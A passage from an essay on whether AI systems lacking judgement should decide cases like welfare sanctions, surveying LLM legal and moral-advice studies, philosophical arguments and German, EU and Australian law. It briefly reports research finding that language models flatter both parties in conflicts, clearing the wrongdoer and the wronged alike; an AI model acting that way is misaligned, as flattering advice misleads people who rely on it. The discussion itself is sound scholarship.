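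GPT-4o's strictness is arguably a strength. If a judge's job is to follow precedent, GPT-4o did that job better. Precedent lets people find out in advance what the law requires of them. Two defendants who have done the same thing should also get the same decision, and a judge who is more lenient with people he likes will probably be harsher with people whose accent or appearance he dislikes.

Posner and Saran see GPT-4o's adherence to rules as a weakness. They argue that human judges' ability to depart from a rule when following it would have bad results is valuable, even if it makes them less consistent. They also point out that GPT-4o decided much as law students had on the same test. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" A Washington Post column,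 excerpted in the school's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the result reveals either human judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom, and that the two may be the same.

The comparison with students counts against GPT-4o only if experienced judges decide this kind of case better than students do, which is the point in dispute. Students might apply the rule more faithfully than judges do because they learned it recently.

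The experiment also doesn't show whether the judges were wise, because it varied how sympathetic the defendant was. Wisdom about rules is the ability to see that a rule was not meant for a particular case. The gatekeeper shows this ability when he lets the ambulance into the park. Letting in a motorist because he has a nice smile would not show it, and a sympathetic war criminal is much more like that motorist. To test for the gatekeeper's ability, researchers would need cases in which a precedent plainly applies but following it would defeat its purpose. A model that departed from precedent in those cases, and ignored charm in all of them, would be exercising judgement in the basic sense.

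Formalism also does not imply that GPT-4o would sanction Ada. Under the benefit rules, it matters whether she had a good reason, so her disconnection letter is legally relevant, unlike the defendant's charm, and a strict follower of those rules has to consider it.

Posner suggests that models are formalists because they learn from the "official story" of the law, the published opinions in which judges give legal reasons and leave out sympathy, politics and the wish to avoid being overruled. He also doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision. That doubt is fair, but by his own account human judges' opinions also leave out their real motives. When a case could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This last reason for keeping human judges does not depend on how well they perform.

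### Moral advice

Researchers usually evaluate moral advice by asking people what they think of it, because there is no official answer to check it against. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues took fifty dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. They had GPT-4o answer the same letters, and 900 Americans rated the advice. On average the raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

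The result is impressive against such a distinguished opponent, but as the word "perceived" in the title indicates, it reflects the raters' impressions of the advice. None of them had to live with it. They may also have liked GPT-4o's writing style, which is patient and orderly and tends to acknowledge everybody's feelings. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a 2023 pilot study that tried to remove this advantage. It used twenty of Appiah's dilemmas and gave GPT-4 one of his replies to imitate, so that participants would compare the content of the advice more than its style. Participants included people with knowledge and experience of ethical decisions, whose opinion ought to count for more.

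*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 299 US adults rated explanations of why certain acts were wrong, without being told who or what had written them. They rated GPT-4's explanations above those written by people on almost every measure, including how virtuous the author seemed. When asked to pick out the machine's explanations, they did better than chance, possibly because those explanations were too good to pass for a person's. However, the human explanations came from university students, and on Aristotle's account, writing a good explanation is not evidence of virtue.

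A better test of judgement is whether advice changes when, and only when, it should. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested part of this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They gave people and several language models the same dilemmas and varied the wording of the questions. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded, while the human participants did not. Someone who asked such a model whether to report a colleague's fiddled expenses might be told no, and might get the same answer if she asked whether to keep quiet about them. The models also preferred doing nothing to acting, more strongly than people did. Cheung and colleagues traced both tendencies to the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, so developers may be able to remove them.

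In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested language models for flattery. They took conflicts in which one party was at fault and described each conflict to the models once from each side. In 48 per cent of cases, the models' replies cleared both the wrongdoer and the person wronged of any fault. Such advice would please raters who each hear one side of a story, but it would be useless to a couple trying to settle an argument.

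Answers can also vary when the question stays the same. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put two dilemmas to two OpenAI models a thousand times each. In the trolley problem, you can pull a lever to divert a runaway tram from five people towards one. In the footbridge version, you can stop it only by pushing a man into its path.

| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal |
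|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

A user who asked GPT-4o once about the lever would have got a definite answer about seven times in ten, with no hint that the next user might get the opposite one. People disagree about the lever too, but one person doesn't usually change their answer within a few minutes. But GPT-4o never advised pushing the man, so it did respond to the difference between the two cases, which many moral philosophers consider important.

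These models are all old now, and their successors may well be steadier. Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026) that developers should test not only whether a model's answers look good but whether it is competent, meaning that it gives the right answer because of the morally relevant facts. The decision in Ada's file should change if the disconnection letter is removed, but not if her name or the politeness of her call is changed.

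### What agreement can and cannot show

TASTE and many proposed tests of legal and moral decisions measure how often a machine agrees with people. This works well when people agree with one another for good reasons, but can be misleading otherwise.

Suppose that 60 out of 100 tribunal judges would excuse a certain claimant and 40 would not. Two judges picked at random will agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a program that always gives the majority's answer will agree with a randomly picked judge 60 per cent of the time. The program would therefore pass a test that required it to agree with judges as often as they agree with one another, and it could do so by predicting the majority's answer, without weighing anything in the case. If the 40 are right, a program that gave the correct answer would fail the test, because it would agree with a randomly picked judge only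 40 per cent of the time.

Researchers can leave out disputed cases, as Baig and colleagues did when they kept only confident scores that were far apart. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes the close calls, where people most want judgement. A machine that did well on the remaining cases might still do badly on the close calls.

Another option is to pick one expert. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program trained by a medical ethicist. She scored possible responses to each case, such as a patient refusing treatment, on four moral duties and marked the one she considered right. The program worked out a procedure that reproduced all her answers. It needed a single answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best it could predict what its trainer would advise, and another hospital's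 ethicist might have advised something else. Matching Appiah's verdicts would have the same limitation, since many philosophers disagree with him.

Predictions, and some kinds of research, can be checked by waiting to see what happens. Ada's case can't be. If an official excuses her and she attends every interview for the next year, that doesn't prove she had a good reason in March. A tribunal could overturn the decision, but its ruling, though legally binding, would be one more human opinion. Philosophical arguments also have no practical result that shows whether they are any good, which is why *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for them.

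Agreement among judges can still reveal a system's failures. If nearly every judge would excuse Ada and the system sanctions her, it has probably failed. In disputed cases, it is more useful to test how the system's decisions change with the facts and whether its reasons hold up under questioning. People with different moral views can often agree on whether it took the letter into account.

Test scores cannot show whether a machine experiences anything when it decides, because an answer gets the same mark whether or not anyone felt anything while producing it. Asking the model about its feelings would not settle the question either, because it learned to talk about feelings from text written by people who have them.

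## Does lacking judgement disqualify a decision-maker?

A critic could say that a machine lacks judgement because nothing matters to it, even if it passes every test of judgement that researchers have devised. Even if the critic is right, we can conclude that machines must not decide cases like Ada's only if we also accept the linking premise, that whatever lacks judgement must not make such decisions. The premise can sound obvious, since a decision that requires judgement seems to need a decision-maker who has some.

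People can have at least four reasons for saying that a decision requires judgement. They may want the decision to be right. They may think the person affected deserves a certain kind of respect, or that somebody has to be responsible for the outcome. Or they may think that only a being with judgement can have the right to decide, which is a question of legitimacy. A machine without judgement might meet some of these demands but not others.

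### A system that matches an excellent panel

Suppose the DWP sets up a panel to decide whether claimants had a good reason for missing an interview. Its members are a retired tribunal judge, a welfare adviser and a woman who once lived on Universal Credit. They read each file, talk it over and write down their reasons, and everyone who deals with them thinks they are excellent.

For two years, a computer system reviews the same files as the panel without seeing the panel's decisions. It reaches the same verdict as the panel every time, even in close cases, and gives the same reasons. When researchers remove the disconnection letter from Ada's file, both the system and the panel change their verdict.

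The department then lets the system decide without the panel. The system excuses Ada and sanctions Jeremy, as the panel would have done. No real system has a record like this, but because the example rules out bad decisions, any remaining objection must have another basis.

### Getting the decision right

Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, treated a computer's competence, like a person's, as a matter for evidence, which included its record and the justifications it could give. The record is enough when the standards are clear, as in betting on horses, where a gambler who keeps winning doesn't have to explain how. Justifications matter more when the standards are fuzzy. It may be impossible to count how many of a professor's grades were correct, but one can ask why she gave a particular essay a B.

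Moor's example of a program that could justify its decisions was MYCIN, a 1970s medical system that recommended antibiotics. It used more than 200 rules and could show a doctor how it had reached its advice. In an early evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable. The experts sometimes disagreed with one another about the right treatment, so the score was not conclusive evidence that MYCIN's advice was right, but a doctor could also check its reasoning about her own patient.

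"Good reason" is a fuzzy standard, and the matching system does as well as the panel on both kinds of evidence. Moor thought examining a computer's inner workings could be very useful in practice, but good enough performance would be sufficient on its own. People routinely trust a colleague's competence without knowing what goes on in her brain. So if judgement matters only because it produces right decisions, Ada and Jeremy have lost nothing.

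Weizenbaum wrote that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused lacking information with lacking competence. A doctor from far away may treat a community's patients better than anyone who grew up there, and a computer that has never had an infection may be very good at choosing antibiotics.

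Moor also rejected some simple rules for limiting computers. One would keep them out of any decision that people want to make themselves, but he thought saving many lives would be a strong reason to let a computer decide if it made better diagnoses than people. Another would keep them out of any decision that people make better. Moor thought a slightly worse computer might still be preferable where the work is dangerous or very dull. He even questioned the rule that people must always be able to override a computer. If computers drove more safely than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever passengers took over, he thought there would be a persuasive moral case against letting passengers do so.

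The only thing he would never let computers decide is what our basic goals and values should be and how to rank them. We judge other decisions by whether they serve those goals, but we have no further standard for judging a change in the goals themselves.

Pamuk proposes comparing the mistakes of people and machines by how likely and how harmful they are, which shows how much this exception covers. Imagine that in every 1,000 cases officials wrongly sanction 40 claimants and wrongly excuse 60, while a system less perfect than the matching one wrongly sanctions 20 and wrongly excuses 120. The system makes 140 mistakes to the officials' 100. But if a wrongful sanction is more than three times as bad as a wrongful excuse, the system does less harm, because 20 fewer wrongful sanctions outweigh 60 more wrongful excuses.

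Somebody has to decide how bad a wrongful sanction is, and on Moor's view that must be a person. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Johnson (2025) argues that people cannot reserve questions of value for themselves in this way, because values are too closely intertwined with computers' decisions. The example supports her up to a point, since a system trained on old cases will strike some balance between the two mistakes even if no minister chose one. But officials can work out that balance from the system's record and have the developers change it. People can therefore control the priorities without making every decision that involves those priorities.

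Pamuk admitted that framing the question as a weighing of errors might show that she was already "hopelessly in the grip of algorithmic thinking". Her method does leave something out, because even the most careful count of the department's mistakes won't show whether the department treated Jeremy with respect.

### What Jeremy might still want

Jeremy has more to complain about than Ada, because he lost. But he cannot say that better decision-makers would have excused him, since the panel would have sanctioned him too. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka holds that an automated decision can wrong someone even when human experts would have agreed with it.

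Susienka argues that when a decision could change somebody's life, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, a person should bear its moral weight. Bearing that weight means endorsing the decision for this particular individual while understanding what it will do to them. She relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are persons. A judge can recognise a defendant as an equal in a vulnerable position, but Susienka thinks a machine cannot. She draws partly on the right-reasons argument about weapons, but her own concern is with people who already have duties to each other, such as doctors and their patients.

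Part of her objection would not apply to the matching system. She complains that AI judges people by statistics about others, such as those who share their postcode, when they deserve a judgement about their own case. But the system's reasons for sanctioning Jeremy are about his own attendance and mix-up. Her remaining objection is that nobody has read those reasons and adopted them as their own.

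The bored official with forty files wasn't much burdened by the decisions either. Susienka would presumably count this against him, because she thinks a person making a life-changing decision ought to be moved by it. A right to a human decision would then have to be a right to an attentive human, which is harder to provide than a signature. She also doubts that having a person approve the machine's verdicts would be enough, since people under pressure to save time would rarely overrule it.

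How much this matters depends on the stakes. Jeremy lives with his parents, so a sanction may be little more than a nuisance to him, while for Ada it could leave her children without light and heating. Susienka would let public debate settle which decisions are serious enough to require a human, and expects them to be mostly about liberty, health and relationships. She also accepts that someone who has suffered years of biased treatment might prefer a machine, and she does not want to prevent that choice. This makes her conclusion weaker than a ban, because a claimant could waive the right to a human decision.

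Susienka also worries about the people who stop deciding. Someone who has to apply a rule to one claimant after another may start to ask whether the rule is any good. The system matches the panel's verdicts and reasons, but the panel's members could also have told the minister that fortnightly interviews were achieving nothing. Herzog worried about a similar loss when she defended officials' chances to talk to one another. The department could partly make up for this loss by publishing the system's reasons and asking somebody to look for patterns in them, though that person would lack the experience of refusing people money.

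*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, also holds that the problem with computers' decisions is their nature, not their quality. When a moral agent harms me, I can say that the agent wronged me. If the system makes a mistake, Jeremy can't say that the system wronged him, but he can say that the department did by relying on it, provided that somebody in the department has to answer him.

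### Somebody to answer for it

In 1979, the year of Moor's article, IBM warned in a presentation slide that a computer must never make a management decision, because nobody can hold it accountable. Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) notes that computers now make many high-stakes decisions anyway. Moor also observed that one cannot sue a computer, but he concluded that people who let a computer decide have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent it is and why it should decide instead of a person. He feared that economic pressure would make them stop asking.

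Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, take a position closer to the slide. They argue that governments have a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. A single welfare decision can be one of these. They say a human must be present in the act of making such a decision, and that supervising from a distance or reviewing the result afterwards is not enough.

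They contrast their view with Weizenbaum's, which rested on computers' lack of compassion and wisdom. Theirs leaves open how well machines decide, so it doesn't need the claim that machines lack judgement. A machine with superb judgement would be just as unsuitable if it could not bear responsibility. This makes the Non-Delegable Core much harder to overturn with test results, but anyone who accepts it is no longer basing their case on machines' lack of judgement.

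Parliament could address part of the concern by going further than the 1998 Act and making a named official answer for each of the matching system's decisions, as well as for its operation. Jeremy could then question that official and appeal, and the official could lose her job. Engin and colleagues would not accept this. They argue that it is not enough for humans to design the rules, because decisions in the core are precisely those that no rules settle beforehand. They also reject having a second AI system check the first, because this adds another link to the chain of authority without ending it in a person. They concede that algorithms can be more consistent and easier to challenge than officials, but say that these advantages improve what a system does, "not who answers for it".

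That reply works against anyone who offers consistency as a substitute for responsibility, but it does not show why the responsible person must be present. By the paper's own account, a minister traditionally answers for every decision made under his authority, and he is absent from nearly all of them. One could reply that a civil servant was present, but it is unclear why a minister can answer for an official he has never met and not for a system that he chose, tested for two years and can switch off. Responsibility seems to require only that somebody has the power to investigate a decision and undo it, which is less than the paper demands.

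Their argument about what happens in practice is stronger. They describe a paradox in which better systems make people more willing to defer, until human oversight is only nominal. Their example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to benefit claimants. Officials gradually removed the human checks, hundreds of thousands of debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. But Robodebt performed terribly, so it is a better example of lost responsibility than of excessive trust in a good system.

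*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) supports the paradox more directly. In this experiment, AI recommendations that came with reasons influenced people's moral judgements about as much as social pressure from other humans did, while unexplained recommendations had less effect. The experiment used only 18 dilemmas and needs repeating with larger and more varied groups. Still, the matching system gives excellent reasons, so an official working beside it would probably keep agreeing with it. She would also be right to agree, so it is hard to say what her presence would add.

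### Choices that nobody should have to answer for

Danaher, who also questioned the codifiability argument, argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that it is sometimes better if nobody is responsible. Danaher defines a tragic choice as one in which moral demands conflict and no decision can satisfy them all, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, Danaher compares this to a conflict between desires, which, unlike a conflict between beliefs, can continue after it has been decided. If you are unsure whether you got married on a Friday or a Saturday, looking up the date removes one of the beliefs. But someone who gives up a summer in New York for a holiday in Aruba may still want New York, and the doctor who saves the younger patient may still feel that she failed the older one.

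People cope with such choices by convincing themselves that there was no real conflict, by accepting responsibility and living with the regret, or by passing the choice to somebody else. When they pass it to other people, those people bear the distress instead. Social media companies, for instance, pay moderators to look at traumatic material so that the rest of us don't have to. Danaher argues that handing some of these choices to machines could reduce the distress, because machines do not suffer over them. We would get this benefit only if we stopped looking for a person to blame afterwards.

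The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people cannot shed responsibility in this way. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget between treatments, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that when a choice is truly tragic, it may be unfair to hold the managers responsible even if they made it themselves. He also separates the decision to delegate from the decision that follows. Two farmers who quarrel over a shared field may be right to send the dispute to an arbitrator, however the arbitrator divides the field.

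This is persuasive about blame but less so about explanations. The older patient's family may have nobody to blame, but they can still reasonably ask whether his age counted against him and who decided that it should. Danaher says we might sometimes prefer a system that does not reveal how it weighs competing values, since making the trade-offs explicit can put the burden back on people. In a public hospital this gives up too much, because the family cannot challenge a policy if nobody will say what it is. He does want open debate about whether to delegate, partly because companies may call an ordinary choice tragic to escape responsibility for it.

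Ada's case is not tragic in Danaher's sense, since excusing her leaves nobody else without money. A hardship fund with enough left for only one of two families would come closer. If the matching system chose between them, the panel's members would be less anxious. Danaher would count this as a benefit, whereas Susienka thinks the family that gets nothing deserves a decision from someone who feels the weight of refusing them. The panel's anxiety might be valuable if it made them check the file again, but in this example checking would not change the result. It is then hard to see what the family gains from that anxiety, unless knowing about it would give them some comfort.

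### Who has the right to decide

Moor distinguished the power to make decisions from the ability to make them. Many Americans may be able to make a president's decisions well, but only one at a time has the power to do so. Likewise, wisdom alone would not have entitled the three members of the panel to rule on missed interviews and stop people's money. The department had to appoint them. The bored official could make binding decisions because he held the post.

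This counts against the linking premise as a claim about legitimacy. Judgement alone does not give someone the right to decide, and in ordinary administration that right does not depend on judgement. Parliament could appoint the matching system by statute. To show that this would be wrong, critics need a reason why some powers should never be given to a machine.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue from democratic equality, because they expect the argument that humans catch machines' mistakes to weaken as technology improves. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should themselves be open to the effects of such decisions, so that the judge and the judged could in some meaningful sense change places. Their main example is the criminal jury, where a juror can look at the defendant and think that she might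 have been on trial herself. They suggest that the law will be ready for robot jurors once there are also robot defendants.

The panel member who once lived on Universal Credit clearly meets this standard. The retired judge has a good pension and will probably never have to claim, although he could in theory lose everything. If that theoretical possibility is enough, role reversal is a very easy standard for a human judge to meet. But if the chance has to be realistic, many judges and officials would fail along with the machine.

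In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. But the matching system is lenient with the same people as the panel, and for the same reasons. If that isn't mercy, it must be because only a being who might one day need mercy can show it. This fits how people talk about mercy, but a claimant who keeps her money is no worse off because the leniency came from the system rather than the panel.

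Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if role reversal matters because it discourages harshness, it may be enough that the legislators who approve an AI judge could be judged by it. But this reply works only if role reversal is a means to something else. Someone who thinks free people should be judged by their equals, whatever the consequences, will not accept a substitute.

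The right to decide a case is also separate from the right to make the rule. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) imagines AI that carries out every task flawlessly but has no authority over what the tasks are for. One example is an applicant who gets a clear and correct decision from a public agency but cannot reach anyone who can explain the reasons for the rule. Jeremy might likewise accept that the system applied the good-reason test properly and still want to argue about having to attend every fortnight.

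Yao also warns that delegation can erode people's ability to question the results. After ten years with the matching system, the department might employ nobody who had ever decided a missed-interview case. Claimants' lives and the benefit rules would have changed by then, but the claim that the system matches an excellent panel would still rest on a ten-year-old comparison. This is a problem for accuracy as well as legitimacy, because Moor's method depends on people who can tell a good justification from a bad one. The department would have been wiser to keep the panel working on a sample of the files.

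### What people object to

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray report nine studies of attitudes to machines that make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People generally disliked the idea, even when the decisions turned out well. Bigman and Gray linked this aversion to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel.

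Bigman and Gray tried to reduce the aversion by limiting the machine to giving advice and by making it seem more expert and more able to feel. Some of these changes helped, but the aversion was hard to eliminate. According to the American Council on Science and Health's *Moral Judgments Are Better Left To Humans Not Machines*, people chose an expert machine over an inexpert human, but preferred the human when both were equally knowledgeable. Competence evidently matters, though most people would probably still choose the panel over the system that matches it.

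Later experiments also suggest that people react both to the decision and to who makes it. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants who considered the trolley problem seemed to care more about whether a human or an AI was deciding than about the choice itself. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants reported more anger and fear, and less sympathy, towards an AI driver than towards a human one. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) presents evidence that these differences depend on how much agency and experience people see in the machine, which is close to Bigman and Gray's explanation.

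None of this shows which of the four reasons people have in mind. Someone who believes a machine cannot think may still expect it to decide badly next time, even after hearing about one good outcome. Someone who believes it cannot feel may be thinking of respect. To separate the two, researchers could show people a long record like the matching system's and see whether they still object. They could then test whether it helps to add a named official who answers for mistakes.

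One of Bigman and Gray's remedies may also have a drawback. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* describes an experiment in which participants led to see more of a mind in an AI system held the system more responsible for a wrong and the company less responsible. The effects were small and only just statistically significant on one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. But if they are real, a department that gave its system a warm voice to make claimants more comfortable might also make it easier for its managers to avoid blame.

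The aversion matters for legitimacy in Abiri's sense, which depends on what people believe. A system that most claimants reject lacks this legitimacy, no matter how good its decisions are. But the aversion does not show that people are right to object.

### What each reason supports

The table rests on the assumption that machines lack judgement in whatever sense matters to each reason. It shows what would follow if this lack were contingent and what would follow if it were ontological.

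| Why the decision requires judgement | If the gap is contingent | If the gap is ontological |
|---|---|---|
| To get it right | A temporary ban, until a system's record and reasons are as good as those of good officials | A ban only where the lack leads to worse decisions, which would not cover the matching system |
| To respect the person affected | A right to a human decision in serious cases, until a machine can recognise someone as an equal | A lasting right to a human decision in serious cases, which the person affected could waive |
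| To have someone responsible | A named person who answers for the system's decisions, until machines can answer for their own | The same requirement permanently; a human presence at every decision needs a further argument |
| To be legitimate | No ban from the lack of judgement alone, since the right to decide comes from appointment; role reversal would keep juries human until machines could stand trial | Still no ban from the lack of judgement alone; role reversal would keep juries human for good |

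## Laws that reserve decisions for human judgement

A legislature can reserve a decision for people, however well machines perform, without settling on a reason. The 1947 constitution of the German state of Bremen simply declares that "man outranks technology and machines". Newer rules are narrower, and their drafters have usually justified them by what machines are, how well they perform, or the need for a person to answer for the result. Only a rule based on performance would lose its purpose if machines stopped making mistakes.

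### Discretion in German offices

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a binding decision in an individual case entirely by machine, on two conditions. According to the text reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, another legal provision must permit automation for that kind of decision, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

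An official has discretion when the law lets her choose what to do. If she finds a shed built without permission, for instance, she may be free to order its removal or let it stand. She has a margin of assessment when the courts accept her application of a vague standard as long as it is reasonable, as they often do with examiners' marks.

The decisions that German authorities have fully automated under these conditions are routine. *Germany*, a survey of the country's rules by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), gives broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registration as examples. The provision on fee notices, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, also rules out full automation where the authority has discretion.

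The finance committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, proposed section 35a. It justified the exclusion on the grounds that exercising discretion and assessing an individual case both presuppose a human act of will (quoted in Ludwigs and Velling, 2023, *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*). This is a claim about what machines are rather than how well they would use discretion, so no test result would answer it.

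The idea came from an older dispute. In 1959 the jurist Karl Zeidler doubted that a decision produced by a machine could be an official act, because nobody had willed it. Hans Peter Bull replied in 1964 that officials had willed it when they chose to hand the procedure to the machine, and that this made the result the authority's own. Ludwigs and Velling find Bull's answer convincing. Section 35a in effect applies Bull's view to fee notices and Zeidler's to discretionary decisions, and it is not obvious why the choice to use a machine should be enough for fee notices but not for discretionary decisions. Perhaps a legislature that grants discretion wants somebody to consider each case as it comes, which nobody can do in advance. That would be a better reason than the committee's, but it depends on attention to the case, and a functionalist would deny that attention requires a human will.

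Some German scholars think the limit reflects present technology. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, authorities mostly use deterministic programs, whose steps an official can trace, and these suit standard decisions. On this reading, parliament could relax the section as systems improve, whereas the committee attributes the limit to a difference in kind between machines and people that better systems would not remove.

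Section 35a also does not reserve for humans every decision that requires judgement in the basic sense. German law contains vague terms, such as "prevailing public interest", that the courts apply afresh. An official who applies such a term has no discretion, since in law there is one right answer, but she may have to think hard to find it. Several scholars would keep machines away from these decisions too. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer reply that the section's history does not support reading it so broadly. If the courts treated "good reason" as a term of this kind, section 35a would not stop a computer from deciding Ada's case. The rule would then be narrower than the committee's explanation for it, which covers her case because it mentions the assessment of individual cases as well as discretion.

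Conversely, internal guidelines sometimes limit an official's discretion so much that little choice remains, and in some cases only one choice would be lawful. Automation may then be permissible even though the statute provides for discretion.

Ada would in any case fall under Germany's social code, whose own provision allows full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Such a reason may disappear as technology improves, for example once a system can read letters.

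A companion rule would probably help Ada more. An authority that automates its decisions must still consider any relevant facts that the person reports and the automated procedure would miss. It must therefore consider Ada's disconnection letter, whether a program or an official reads it. The statute in effect covers Meehl's broken-leg case, and it does so on the ground of how well the procedure performs. Under the tax code, by contrast, tax offices check returns by hand if a risk-management system flags them or a random check selects them, and taxpayers can ask for a human by filling in a special field.

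Bavaria chose to regulate almost only how well algorithms perform. Its Digital Act of 2022 drops the restrictions of section 35a and instead requires offices to check their decision-making algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness. The offices must also offer non-digital advice and hearings. A Bavarian authority may therefore be able to automate a decision that an authority in neighbouring Hesse has to leave to an official, although machines can probably do much the same in both states.

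The federal rule may loosen as well. The industry association Bitkom reports that the government's modernisation agenda of October 2025 includes a legal basis for fully automated decisions. According to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), the Bundestag passed amendments to the Act on 21 May 2026. But the changes in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026) concern matters such as email, evidence and early public participation, and do not change section 35a.

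### The European right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right covers decisions by companies as well as public offices. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises the automation and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

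Because of its exceptions, Article 22 of the GDPR reserves much less for human judgement than section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act does. A German official cannot waive section 35a's limit on automating discretionary decisions, but a bank customer can agree to let a computer decide on his loan. He keeps the right to have a person intervene, to give his view and to contest the result.

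The reason for the rule is also different. When the European Commission explained an earlier version in 1992, it worried that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a computer's result because it looks objective, and so abdicate his own responsibilities. This danger comes from how people respond to the machine, so it would remain, and might even get worse, if the machine had excellent judgement.

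In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what "solely" means. Schufa, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. A bank employee may then make the formal decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily enough. A decision can therefore count as automated even if a human signed it, which fits the meaning of delegation used here. The ruling might also apply to a European employment agency that worked as Nevada's planned to.

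Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the objection that this makes the law less certain, because anyone can establish whether a human took part, but it may be very difficult to prove how much influence the score had. This is true, and a rejected applicant has little means of finding out. However, if human participation were enough, any bank could escape the article by having an employee approve each automated decision without reviewing it.

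Britain inherited Article 22 and has since weakened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally automate even significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and give them a way to contest it and get a human to intervene. If a computer sanctioned Ada under these rules, she could get an official to intervene only after she had lost the money.

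### A letter that nobody decided to send

In late 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An official discussed the debt with Mr Pintarich, then entered some details into a computer template. The system produced and sent a letter that the official never read. The letter said the office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, and that this "payout figure" included the interest. Mr Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

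The tax office later said it had not yet decided about the interest, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of it. Mr Pintarich went to court, arguing that if the letter was a decision to cancel the rest, the office could not make a second decision.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the tax office's letter to Pintarich naturally meant that the lump sum would clear his debt, but he lost by two to one. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that, under the majority's test, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. The letter was not a decision because the official had reached no conclusion about the interest. He even believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to cancel so much.

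Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that the majority had described how people usually make decisions, but thought the description was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Government departments already relied on automated systems to decide cases in bulk. He would have asked whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. He reasoned that an official who dictates a letter and signs it without noticing a typist's mistake has still made a decision, and that a court order binds people even if it fails to express what the judge intended. He also pointed out that the bank had lent money relying on the letter.

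The majority relied on an account of what a decision is, which implies that a machine cannot supply something a decision requires. But the test let the tax office disown a letter its own computer had produced, to the detriment of the man who had relied on it. An agency could in theory keep the automated letters it likes and disown the others because no mind produced them. The test could also help people challenge an agency, since an Australian in Ada's position, whose payment a computer had cut, might argue that nobody had decided to cut it.

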